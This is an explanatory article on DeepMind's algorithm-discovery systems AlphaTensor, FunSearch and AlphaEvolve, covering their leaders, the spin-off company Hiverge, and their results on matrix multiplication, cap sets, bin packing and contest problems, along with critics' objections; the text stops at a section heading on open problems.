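# The leaders of DeepMind's algorithm-discovery work: AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

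## Who led the three projects, and where they are now

Algorithm discovery is the use of a computer to find new procedures for solving problems. It depends on an evaluator, a program that runs or checks each proposed solution and scores it automatically, because a search tries thousands or millions of candidates, too many for a person to review. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, published three such systems: AlphaTensor in October 2022, FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

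Alhussein Fawzi led AlphaTensor, which searched for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Fawzi and Bernardino Romera-Paredes led FunSearch, which used programs written by a large language model (a model trained on text and code) to work on open mathematical problems. Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov led AlphaEvolve, which rewrites whole files of code, and Pushmeet Kohli supervised the research programme. Fawzi and Romera-Paredes have since left DeepMind to found Hiverge, a company in Cambridge, England, that sells algorithm discovery to businesses.

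| | AlphaTensor (2022) | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) | Latest confirmed post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhussein Fawzi | Conceived and led the project | Set the vision and chose the problems | Early explorations and discussions | Chief executive, Hiverge (December 2026) |
| Bernardino Romera-Paredes | Supported the conception; helped design the neural network | Conceived the project; wrote the first code with Novikov | Early explorations and discussions | Co-founder, Hiverge (December 2026); chief technology officer (September 2025) |
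| Matej Balog | Helped build the prototype and the training environment | Helped build and test the system | Built the first version with Novikov; coordinated the team | Google DeepMind (May 2025) |
| Alexander Novikov | Helped build the prototype; ran benchmarks | Wrote the first code with Romera-Paredes | Built the first version with Balog; coordinated the team | Google DeepMind (May 2025) |
| Pushmeet Kohli | Supported the conception; gave technical advice | Helped with the conception; gave technical advice | Supervised the research programme | Google DeepMind (May 2025) |

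The roles in the table come mostly from the author contribution statements in the three papers, which list who conceived each project, wrote its code and coordinated the team, but don't name a leader. "Led" is therefore a judgment based on those statements. For Fawzi and Romera-Paredes, press reports and their own company also support it.

### Evaluators and evolutionary search

The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple evaluator used in a search for the largest possible graph (a network of points and links) with a given property. Each candidate is a program that builds a graph. The evaluator runs the program, checks whether the graph has the property and returns the graph's size as the score. Anyone can tell from the score whether a program beats the last one, without understanding how it works. Other evaluators need far more computation, since scoring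 one candidate can mean training and testing a machine learning model.

The need for an evaluator also limits the method. When an answer needs hands-on experiment, as in much of natural science, there may be no program that can score it. Novikov and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve generate candidates by evolutionary search. They keep a pool of programs, alter the better ones, score the results and repeat. Programmers have evolved code this way for decades, but they used to write the rules for altering it by hand. Such rules are hard to design and can miss what matters in a particular problem. An LLM has learned from a great deal of human code and can propose changes without a fixed list of permitted ones, but it can also propose nonsense. When Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch, it said that LLMs' tendency to "hallucinate" false information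 made it hard to get verifiable discoveries from them. FunSearch therefore uses an evaluator to identify the best ideas and builds only on those.

AlphaTensor predates this combination. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, and treated the search for a multiplication scheme as a single-player game.

### From Fawzi's idea to FunSearch

Fawzi dates the idea to "May 2018 or so" in a talk he gave some seven years later, around the time of Hiverge's launch, which appears in transcript as Mindstone's *Algorithm Discovery with The Hive*. In 2018 he was on DeepMind's science team, which also produced AlphaFold, the protein-structure system behind a Nobel Prize. He observed that most algorithms in daily use, such as the standard methods for finding a shortest path, are decades old. They are also general, written to work acceptably on every instance of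 a problem. Fawzi wondered why a computer could not generate new algorithms, each fitted to the cases a particular user has.

Matrix multiplication was the first target. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) explain that it was suitable because many multiplication methods correspond to ways of breaking up one fixed mathematical object, and a computer can check exactly whether a proposed break-up is correct.

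According to the paper's contribution statement, Fawzi conceived the project with support from Romera-Paredes and Kohli. Aja Huang, Thomas Hubert and Julian Schrittwieser developed the initial code for AlphaZero, the board-game system AlphaTensor builds on. Fawzi, Romera-Paredes, Balog, Novikov and two colleagues made an early prototype that learned from worked examples. Balog and Fawzi helped build AlphaTensor's training environment, and Novikov, Fawzi and Hubert developed the benchmarks. Fawzi, Balog, Huang, Hubert and Romera-Paredes share top credit on the paper. Balog presented AlphaTensor in a February 2023 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles (Balog, 2023, *AlphaTensor*).

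Kahn (2025), in *Former Google DeepMind researchers secure $5 million seed round for new company*, says Fawzi led the AlphaTensor team. Dina (2026), in *DeepMind alumni raise $40M for algorithm-hunting startup Hiverge*, says Fawzi and Romera-Paredes led it together. The contribution statement fits Kahn's version a little better, since the idea was Fawzi's and Romera-Paredes supported it.

AlphaTensor had taken several years and, in Fawzi's words in the Mindstone transcript, "the best people in reinforcement learning in the world". No laboratory could repeat that for every problem. The team wanted a method that would carry over from one problem to the next, so it used an LLM to search among ordinary computer programs. Fawzi said an LLM was not enough by itself because a chatbot asked for a faster algorithm returns either something incorrect or something that already exists.

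For FunSearch, the two men's roles were nearly reversed. According to the paper's contribution statement, Romera-Paredes conceived the project with help from Fawzi and Kohli, and Fawzi scoped the problems and developed the vision. Romera-Paredes and Novikov wrote the initial code. Novikov and Mohammadamin Barekatain brought in the language models and experimented with them, and both worked with Balog on evaluating and debugging the system. Press accounts tend to present Fawzi as the central figure here too. Kahn, for example, attributes FunSearch to "Fawzi and the team" without mentioning who had the idea.

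Fawzi won a 2023 award from MIT's Innovators Under 35 for discovering new algorithms with machine learning, according to his RAISE Summit conference biography, *Alhussein Fawzi*.

### AlphaEvolve under Balog and Novikov

The AlphaEvolve white paper describes its contributors' roles in the most detail of the three. Novikov and Balog designed and implemented the initial version, and Novikov and Marvin Eisenberger developed the final one. Novikov, Balog, Ngân Vũ and Kohli developed the project's vision and scoped its problems. Balog, Novikov, Vũ and George Holland coordinated the team, and Kohli supervised and coordinated the research programme. Balog, Novikov and Kohli are the corresponding authors.

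A short list of leaders understates Vũ's role. Vũ coordinated the team and, with Po-Sen Huang, oversaw the practical applications, which are why AlphaEvolve comes up in arguments about AI improving itself. The best known application sped up a kernel, a small, heavily used program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. This shortened the training of Google's Gemini models, on which AlphaEvolve runs. Yanislav Donchev led that work, and Timur Sitdikov led the application to chip design. Both are named in the acknowledgements, not on the author list. Barekatain, from the AlphaTensor and FunSearch teams, was one of five people who led the application to data centres.

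Balog, Novikov, Kohli and Francisco Ruiz co-wrote all three papers, and Holland helped to manage all three projects. Novikov had the most continuous technical role, working on benchmarks for AlphaTensor and then on the first code for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

Two accounts place Fawzi and Romera-Paredes's contribution to AlphaEvolve at the beginning of the project, but differ on how much they did. Hiverge's launch announcement, carried in insideHPC's *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch ‘Algorithm Factory’ with $5M Seed Funding* (2025), says its founders worked "on the early stages" of the system, which suggests they built part of it. Novikov and colleagues do not list the two as authors, but thank them and Ankit Anand for "early explorations and insightful discussions", which does not imply that they built any of it. Kahn's article makes a broader claim in its opening line, introducing the founders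 as researchers who worked on AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve. Of the two, only Romera-Paredes was on the AlphaFold team; Fawzi, by his own account, was doing algorithm discovery in the same science group.

It seems that both men took part before AlphaEvolve reached its final form, and that Balog and Novikov turned the idea into a working system. The two men contributed more through FunSearch, since Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a substantial enhancement of it.

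### Hiverge

Fawzi and Romera-Paredes founded Hiverge with Fawzi's brother Hamza, a professor of applied mathematics at the University of Cambridge. Hamza Fawzi had some connection with the earlier research, since the AlphaTensor paper acknowledges an "H. Fawzi" for discussions of machine learning in mathematics. Kahn calls him a technical advisor to Hiverge, while insideHPC calls him its chief science officer.

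The company announced itself on 16 September 2025, with $5 million of seed funding and six employees. The investment firm Flying Fish Ventures led the round. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also invested.

Its product, the Hive, applies DeepMind's approach to other companies' code. In Fawzi's demonstration in the Mindstone transcript, a customer supplies a description of the problem for the LLM, the existing code, example cases and an evaluation file that defines what to optimise, such as cost or energy. The Hive then evolves the code into a program that engineers can read. Fawzi considers this an advantage over a neural network trained for the same task, which is hard to inspect and may need special chips to run. The company is betting on the 2018 idea again. Dina reports that Fawzi thinks most of the money in algorithm discovery is in methods fitted to one company's problem rather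 than in better general-purpose algorithms.

Hiverge's best documented result is first place in the Beluga Challenge, a contest in which Airbus asked for better ways to load, unload and store the aircraft parts that its Beluga transport plane carries. The Hive started with a planner that did nothing and ended with one of 1,600 lines. Early versions used greedy rules, which take whatever step looks best at the moment, and later ones used more elaborate strategies. Kahn reports that the solution ran 10,000 times faster than the existing algorithm, and Business Weekly's *Hiverge clinches $5m to build ‘algorithm factory’* calls it "several orders of magnitude faster" than classical planners.

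These figures measure how quickly the program produces a plan, but Fawzi says the contest's aim was to keep down the number of times parts have to move. A program that plans quickly may not do that well. The contest win is firmer evidence because Airbus set the problem. Hiverge also reports making an already optimised machine-learning training algorithm three times faster, but Kahn does not identify the algorithm, so the figure is hard to compare with anything at DeepMind.

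On 3 December 2026 Dina reported a new investment of $40 million, bringing the total to about $45 million. Plural, a venture capital firm, led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. The Hive has moved from an Airbus contest to Airbus operations, where it improved how observation satellites plan which images to take while limiting their movements. Hiverge also has customers in high-performance computing, logistics, finance and quantum computing. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, was already using the Hive at launch, though its head of product development spoke then of "strong potential" and did not mention a finished discovery.

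### Google DeepMind after the white paper

The May 2025 AlphaEvolve white paper lists Balog, Novikov and Kohli at Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, shared what Google called "some changes" with Google DeepMind's teams, in a message published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). The white paper appeared fifteen months before that message, so it shows where the three worked at the time but doesn't establish what posts they hold in December 2026. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, is an author of the AlphaTensor paper, and the AlphaEvolve team thanks him for support and advice.

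## AlphaTensor and FunSearch, 2022 to 2024

AlphaEvolve took its method from FunSearch and one of its main test problems, matrix multiplication, from AlphaTensor. The aim in that problem is to get the right answer with as few multiplications as possible. AlphaEvolve has since overtaken both systems, which are now mainly of historical interest.

### Matrix multiplication as a counting problem

The standard method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products. The top right entry, for example, is c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. It adds and subtracts entries before multiplying, then uses some of the products in more than one entry of the answer. Two of the seven products are m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Their sum is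 c₁₂, because the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel. Computing c₁₂ this way still takes two multiplications, but m₃ is also used in c₂₂ and m₅ in c₁₁. Over the whole calculation, this sharing removes one multiplication.

The saving grows because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method. The extra additions matter less as the blocks get bigger, because adding two blocks takes much less computation than multiplying them.

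The same reasoning works for any scheme that multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications and still holds when the entries are blocks. Each time the matrix's side grows by a factor of n, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of R. A matrix of size N = nᵏ therefore needs Rᵏ multiplications, which is N to the power logₙ(R). This power is log₂(8) = 3 for the school method and log₂(7), about 2.807, for Strassen's. A 4 × 4 scheme with 49 multiplications also gives 2.807, and one with 47 would give 2.778, rounded up. The lowest power that any method can approach is the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. Theorists have lowered the known upper bound on ω to about 2.37, but Fawzi and colleagues note that this line of work does not yield practical algorithms.

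Tensor rank is the smallest possible R for a given size. A 4 × 4 × 4 cube of numbers, or tensor, represents the 2 × 2 problem. One side of the cube lists the entries of the first matrix, another those of the second, and the third those of the answer. A cell contains 1 if the product of its two input entries is a term in its output entry, and 0 otherwise, so the cube has eight ones.

A single multiplication in a scheme like Strassen's also corresponds to a cube, described by three lists of weights. The list u gives the weights for combining the entries of the first matrix, v does the same for the second, and w determines where to add the product in the answer. The cell at position (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ, and a cube with this form is a rank-one tensor. A correct scheme with R multiplications is a set of R rank-one tensors that add up exactly to the multiplication tensor. Finding the smallest such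 set is NP-hard in general, which means nobody has an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt one exists. The minimum is unknown even for 3 × 3 matrices.

### AlphaTensor's game

Fawzi and colleagues turned this search into a one-player game that starts with the multiplication tensor. On each move the player picks u, v and w, the program subtracts the rank-one tensor they define from what remains, and the score drops by one point. The game ends when every cell is zero. The subtracted tensors then add up to the original tensor, so they form a multiplication scheme that is correct for all matrices of that size. A game that takes 49 moves scores −49 and gives a scheme with 49 multiplications. If the player reaches the move limit with something left over, the score drops further, by an amount based on an upper bound for the rank of the remainder.

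The game is hard because there are so many possible moves. In the 4 × 4 game, the three lists have 16 entries each. If every entry can be any whole number from −2 to 2, each turn has 5⁴⁸ possible moves (more than 10³³), compared with hundreds in chess and Go.

AlphaTensor handles this much as AlphaZero handled board games. A neural network receives the remaining tensor, samples promising moves and estimates how many more moves the game will take. A tree search uses these to explore continuations before choosing a move. The network then trains on the finished games. Because the researchers cared about the best game rather than the average one, they made the search favour moves with a chance of a very good result.

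A plain version of AlphaZero did substantially worse than AlphaTensor, and two of the team's additions exploit the mathematics of the problem. One uses the fact that a tensor is easy to build from rank-one pieces but hard to break into them. The team generated 5 million tensors from random pieces and trained the network to recover the pieces, alongside its training on the game itself. Training on both worked much better than either alone, even though random tensors have different properties from the matrix multiplication ones.

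The other addition was a change of basis. The same multiplication can be written in different coordinates, which changes the numbers in the tensor but not its rank. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 randomly chosen bases as well as the standard one, and a short solution in any of them translates back into the standard basis. One network learned all the sizes up to 5 × 5, which gave better results than training a separate network for each size. It trained on 64 cores of Google's AI chips, with 1,600 processes playing games, and took about a week to converge.

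### What AlphaTensor found, and the reply from Linz

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Adding and subtracting are the same operation there, so some terms cancel that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 multiplications, though it found more than 14,000 distinct schemes of that length. AlphaEvolve reached 48 in 2025. AlphaTensor did improve ordinary arithmetic for other shapes, such as a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 one, where it cut the best known count from 80 multiplications to 76. By combining its schemes, the team improved the records for more than 70 sizes up to 12 × 12.

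Fewer multiplications do not always make a program faster, so the team also trained a version of AlphaTensor that was penalized for running time on a particular chip. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, reported algorithms 10–20% faster than those commonly used on an Nvidia V100 and a Google TPU v2. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, gives median gains of 8.5% on the Nvidia chip and 10.3% on Google's, at or below the bottom of that range. The new algorithms used no fewer multiplications than Strassen's and more additions, but the compiler could group their operations more efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other.

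AlphaTensor cut the record for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. That record lasted about a week, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week*. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, the latter at the university in Linz, Austria, responded within days with a scheme that uses 95, published in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story* (2022). The capitals in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's thirteen authors. Kauers and Moosbauer also gave a 47-multiplication scheme for 4 × 4 matrices that is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's.

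| Matrices | Arithmetic | School method | Best before AlphaTensor | AlphaTensor | Kauers and Moosbauer, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | 47, by a different scheme |
| 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 100 | 80 | 76 | No result given |

Two months later, Kauers and Moosbauer explained their method in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). It starts with any correct scheme and takes a random walk through others. The basic step, a flip, needs two rank-one terms that share a factor. It replaces A⊗B⊗C and A⊗B′⊗C′ with A⊗B⊗(C + C′) and A⊗(B′ − B)⊗C′, which have the same sum, so the scheme stays correct. Occasionally the walk reaches a scheme in which terms vanish or merge, which saves a multiplication.

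Kauers and Moosbauer derived the reply's 95-multiplication scheme from AlphaTensor's own 96-multiplication scheme, so the neural network had supplied a useful starting point. Their 47-multiplication scheme is more awkward for DeepMind, because they reached it from the 64-multiplication school method without needing a neural network. It's hard to know, though, whether anyone would have looked so soon without AlphaTensor's paper.

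Later researchers have favoured the random walk. Flip-graph searches set the current records for 5 × 5, 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 matrices modulo 2, according to Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026) in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂*. Their program takes over a billion steps a second on one Nvidia H200 and lowered the 7 × 7 record from 248 multiplications to 245.

### How FunSearch works

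For each problem, FunSearch's users write an evaluator and a skeleton rather than design a new game. The skeleton is a program that is complete except for one short Python function. An LLM rewrites that function, and the evaluator runs the whole program and scores the result.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt with the weaker one first. It labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the heading of an empty version 2 for the model to fill in. FunSearch discards the new function if it crashes, runs too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, it adds the function to the pool with its score. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained further on code,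 which the team chose over a better but slower model. An experiment drew on the order of a million samples from it.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, or islands, because a single pool tends to fill up with variations on one decent idea. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

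### Cap sets

The main mathematical test was the cap set problem. It concerns lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, treated as points in an n-dimensional grid. Three different points lie on a line if they add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set of size four, the largest possible. The card game Set is the four-dimensional version, with 81 cards, and the largest collection without a line has 20 cards.

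Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (2025), a paper on a later LLM-based search system, estimates that there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of them. FunSearch's skeleton makes the search manageable by building a cap set greedily. The function that FunSearch evolves gives each point a priority. The skeleton goes through the points from highest priority to lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two already in the set. Any priority function therefore produces a valid cap set, and its score is the size of that set.

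FunSearch started with a program that gave every point the same priority. It evolved this into a program that found a cap set of size 512 in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs reached that size.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension. For large n, the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ elements, and the problem is to find C. In 2017 Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and a co-author proved that C is at most about 2.756. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) raised the lower bound to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. Such lower bounds come from admissible sets, finite collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out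 that finding one finite object can therefore prove something about every large dimension. This makes the problem very well suited to a search with an evaluator.

FunSearch first found an admissible set that raised the bound to 2.2184. With help from the researchers, it then reached 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap between Tyrrell's bound and 2.756. *X-evolve* has since raised the bound to 2.2203.

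### Why search for a program, and what Ellenberg contributed

FunSearch looks for a program that generates a solution, such as a list of points, whereas most computer searches look for the list itself. The admissible set behind the 2.2202 bound has 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it has a few lines. A short program can't describe a large random-looking collection, so searching among short programs favours solutions with a pattern. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think this explains why FunSearch could handle much larger cases than traditional solvers. This explanation is reasonable for cap sets, where the best known solutions are highly structured, but the same preference would be a handicap on problems whose best solutions have no pattern.

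People can also read the programs FunSearch writes. The function behind the 2.2184 bound treated its twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. Nobody had known of this symmetry. The researchers then restricted FunSearch to sets that had it, which shrank the search enough to reach larger dimensions and raise the bound to 2.2202.

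Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, credits Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, with spotting the symmetry. The paper says only that "we" noticed it. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a critic of the publicity around FunSearch, calls this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit". That seems too high, since Ellenberg needed FunSearch's code to see the pattern, but the best bound depended on a mathematician reading the output and changing the question. Ellenberg valued the programs for the same reason, calling them "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers" in the announcement by Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), *FunSearch*.

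### Bin packing

The team also tried FunSearch on a practical problem called online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two common rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that can take the item. FunSearch began with best fit and evolved the function that ranks the bins.

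The table shows the percentage by which each rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins. OR1 and OR4 are standard benchmark sets, and OR4 has more items. The Weibull sets come from a random distribution that resembles many real scheduling problems.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
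| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For the OR tests, FunSearch trained only on problems the size of OR1's, yet its advantage grew on larger problems. Its rules put an item in the tightest bin only when the fit is very close. Otherwise they usually put it in a roomier bin, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item can fill.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch's rules with two simple ones, and Davis could not establish whether those two were the best available. The paper cites earlier evolved rules that beat best fit by remembering past items. The result shows that FunSearch can fit a rule to a known kind of data, which is useful to a company with a steady workload, but the tests used generated data rather than a working system.

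### The limits of each system

AlphaTensor could use only coefficients from a list fixed in advance, so it might miss good schemes that need other numbers. Its larger problem was that few questions can be expressed as tensor games. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, writes that DeepMind has conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end, because the team could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication. Davis doesn't cite a source for the concession, and the claim about matrix multiplication is slightly too strong. AlphaTensor also found small schemes for multiplying a skew-symmetric matrix by a vector, and the researchers used them to work out and prove a general method that roughly halves the number of multiplications. But that problem is closely related to the original one, and DeepMind's later systems did take a different approach.

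FunSearch applies to a wider range of problems than AlphaTensor, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues set out three conditions. The evaluator must be fast, the score must show degrees of improvement, and the user must be able to isolate one part of the program to evolve. Theorem proving did not qualify because it was unclear how to give a partial proof a useful score.

Davis mainly objects that the language model shows very little mathematical understanding, since its prompt contains two versions of a function and does not mention the problem or the rest of the program. The FunSearch team largely agrees on the facts, describing the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas", but disagrees about how much this matters. FunSearch is weak evidence that language models can reason about mathematics, but the model's understanding doesn't matter to someone who only wants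 a larger cap set, as long as the evaluator is sound. Davis also saw "essentially zero reason" to expect FunSearch or related techniques to help with pressing scientific and engineering problems. By June 2026, the FunSearch co-author Omar Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch: Program Search Using LLMs*, was describing the approach as very widely applied, although most of that use came with later systems.

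### Programming contests in 2024

In late 2024 a DeepMind team that included Balog and Novikov tested FunSearch against human programmers. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) used past problems from Hash Code, a Google contest in which teams tried to find the best solutions they could to problems too hard to solve exactly. For each task, the researchers wrote a greedy program, usually about 200 lines long. FunSearch then evolved the scoring function that chose the program's next step, this time using the general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

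The results reached the top 1% of teams in all eight qualifying rounds from 2015 to 2022, and beat the first-placed team in five. Before evolution, the programs ranged from below the 20th percentile in 2018 to above the 90th in 2022, and none reached the top 1%. The 2015 task was to arrange servers so that a data centre could survive a failure. The researchers' own scoring function earned 348 points. Two hours of evolution raised this to 405, enough for second place, and a longer run reached 413 and first place. The contest lasted four hours, so a two-hour run would have left a team two hours to write the greedy program. Limited to two hours of evolution, FunSearch would still have qualified for the finals in all but two of the years.

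These were old contests, so Gemini may have seen solutions during training. Veličković and colleagues argue that it did not simply recall them, since most of the best functions emerged through chains of 10 to 30 small improvements. Stronger evidence comes from their test on an AtCoder contest held in November 2024, after the model's release. They estimated that FunSearch's solution would have placed between 9th and 17th, but they did not enter the live contest and based the estimate on test cases they generated themselves.

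The contest code also weakens the claim that evolved programs are easy to read. The winning function for a 2018 task about scheduling self-driving cars is full of finely tuned constants. According to one comment, the code sorts rides by distance, but it sorts them by their position in the list. Another line was meant to add 2,000 points but does nothing because of a typing error.

Some tasks needed two scoring rules, such as one for placing a server and another for assigning it to a group. FunSearch could evolve only one function, so the researchers put both rules in that function and added a switch between them. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files, so it doesn't need this workaround.

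## AlphaEvolve, 2025 and 2026

DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve on open problems in mathematics and on the software and chips that run Google's services. Since July 2026 any Google Cloud customer has been able to use it too.

### One turn of the loop

The user supplies a working program and marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change. Those parts can be as crude as one-line functions that return a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, which returns one or more scores. The user can add background such as equations or research papers.

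The user must also choose whether to evolve a program that builds a solution directly, as FunSearch's programs did, or one that searches for a solution within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits problems whose best solutions are highly symmetric, and that searching suits other problems.

AlphaEvolve starts each turn by picking one program from its database of earlier programs as the parent and others as inspiration. In the white paper's illustration, which evolves an image classifier, the parent labels 86.2% of images correctly and another earlier program 79.6%. The prompt contains both programs, their scores and a request for a new idea. Gemini's reply describes the network as too small and suggests doubling the number of blocks from three to six and changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network during training. For each edit, the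 reply contains the exact lines to remove and the new ones, and AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent to make a new program.

The evaluator then tests the new program in stages of rising difficulty, so a program that fails a small, quick test never reaches the tests that take more compute. A separate LLM call can grade qualities the user cares about that are hard to score in code, such as simplicity. AlphaEvolve stores the program and its scores in the database for later turns. The database has islands, like FunSearch's, and also keeps good programs of different kinds so that the search doesn't narrow too early.

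AlphaEvolve runs many turns at once. In the 2025 experiments, the faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, steadily supplied candidates, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally suggested better ones.

### What changed from FunSearch

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
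| Time to score a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips at once |
| LLM samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Larger LLMs | No benefit | Better results |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluators because it needs fewer samples. Novikov and colleagues say that evaluating each new program can feasibly take around 100 hours of computing. Davis called the reduction in samples "remarkable and unexpected" and wanted a fuller explanation of how the team achieved it. The white paper describes edits to a chip design written in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, so Davis was mistaken to doubt that AlphaEvolve had worked in any language but Python.

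The team ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters, on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. In one, the LLM always received the original program, so it could not build on earlier improvements. In another, the prompt had no background about the problem. Both changes made the results worse on both tasks. On matrix multiplication, the team also tried using only a small LLM, evolving only one part of the file, and switching off a feature that lets the LLM improve its own instructions. Each of these changes also made the results worse.

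These tests support the design, though they cover only two mathematical tasks, with three runs of each setting. They also suggest that AlphaEvolve should improve as Gemini does, whereas FunSearch did not improve with larger models.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication schemes, whereas AlphaTensor had searched for them directly. It started with a standard method that begins with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they nearly form a correct scheme. The evaluator ran each new version of the program from several random starting points and rounded the entries to whole or half numbers to make sure the scheme was exact. It scored each version by the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often the program reached that number.

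AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from a search program that had gone through 15 rounds of changes. These added random noise to help the program explore, and a penalty that pushed the entries in its solutions towards whole numbers and half-integers. The program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (which include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's method twice requires. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes, but only matched the existing records of 23 multiplications for 3 × 3 matrices and 93 for 5 × 5.

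The figure of 48 drew an objection because Abraham Waksman had published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications. His method relies on two numbers having the same product in either order. To compute a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, for example, one can multiply (a₁ + b₂) by (a₂ + b₁), then subtract a₁a₂ and b₁b₂. These last two products can be reused, since a₁a₂ is the same for every entry in a row of the answer and b₁b₂ is the same for every entry in a column. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 32 multiplications for the entries, 8 for the rows and 8 for the columns, a total of 48, and Waksman saved two more.

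The trick fails when the entries are themselves matrices, because AB and BA are usually different. Novikov and colleagues reply to this objection in a footnote, without naming Waksman. They say the known schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications do not correspond to breaking up the multiplication tensor and so cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

The reply is sound, since recursion makes a saving on small matrices matter for large ones. Google DeepMind (2025) was less careful in its publicity. It announced the scheme as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, "previously known as the best in this setting", in a sentence that did not mention recursion. For a single pair of 4 × 4 complex matrices, Waksman's method already used fewer multiplications than either Strassen's algorithm or the new scheme.

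Davis doubted that the new scheme had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the scheme could need anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications on matrices of real numbers. Later in June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication scheme that avoids complex numbers, which answers this objection. Davis's other objection still holds, because applying a 48-multiplication scheme recursively gives a running time of about n to the power 2.792, only slightly better than Strassen's 2.807 and far above the theoretical record of about 2.37 at the time.

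### Open problems in mathematics

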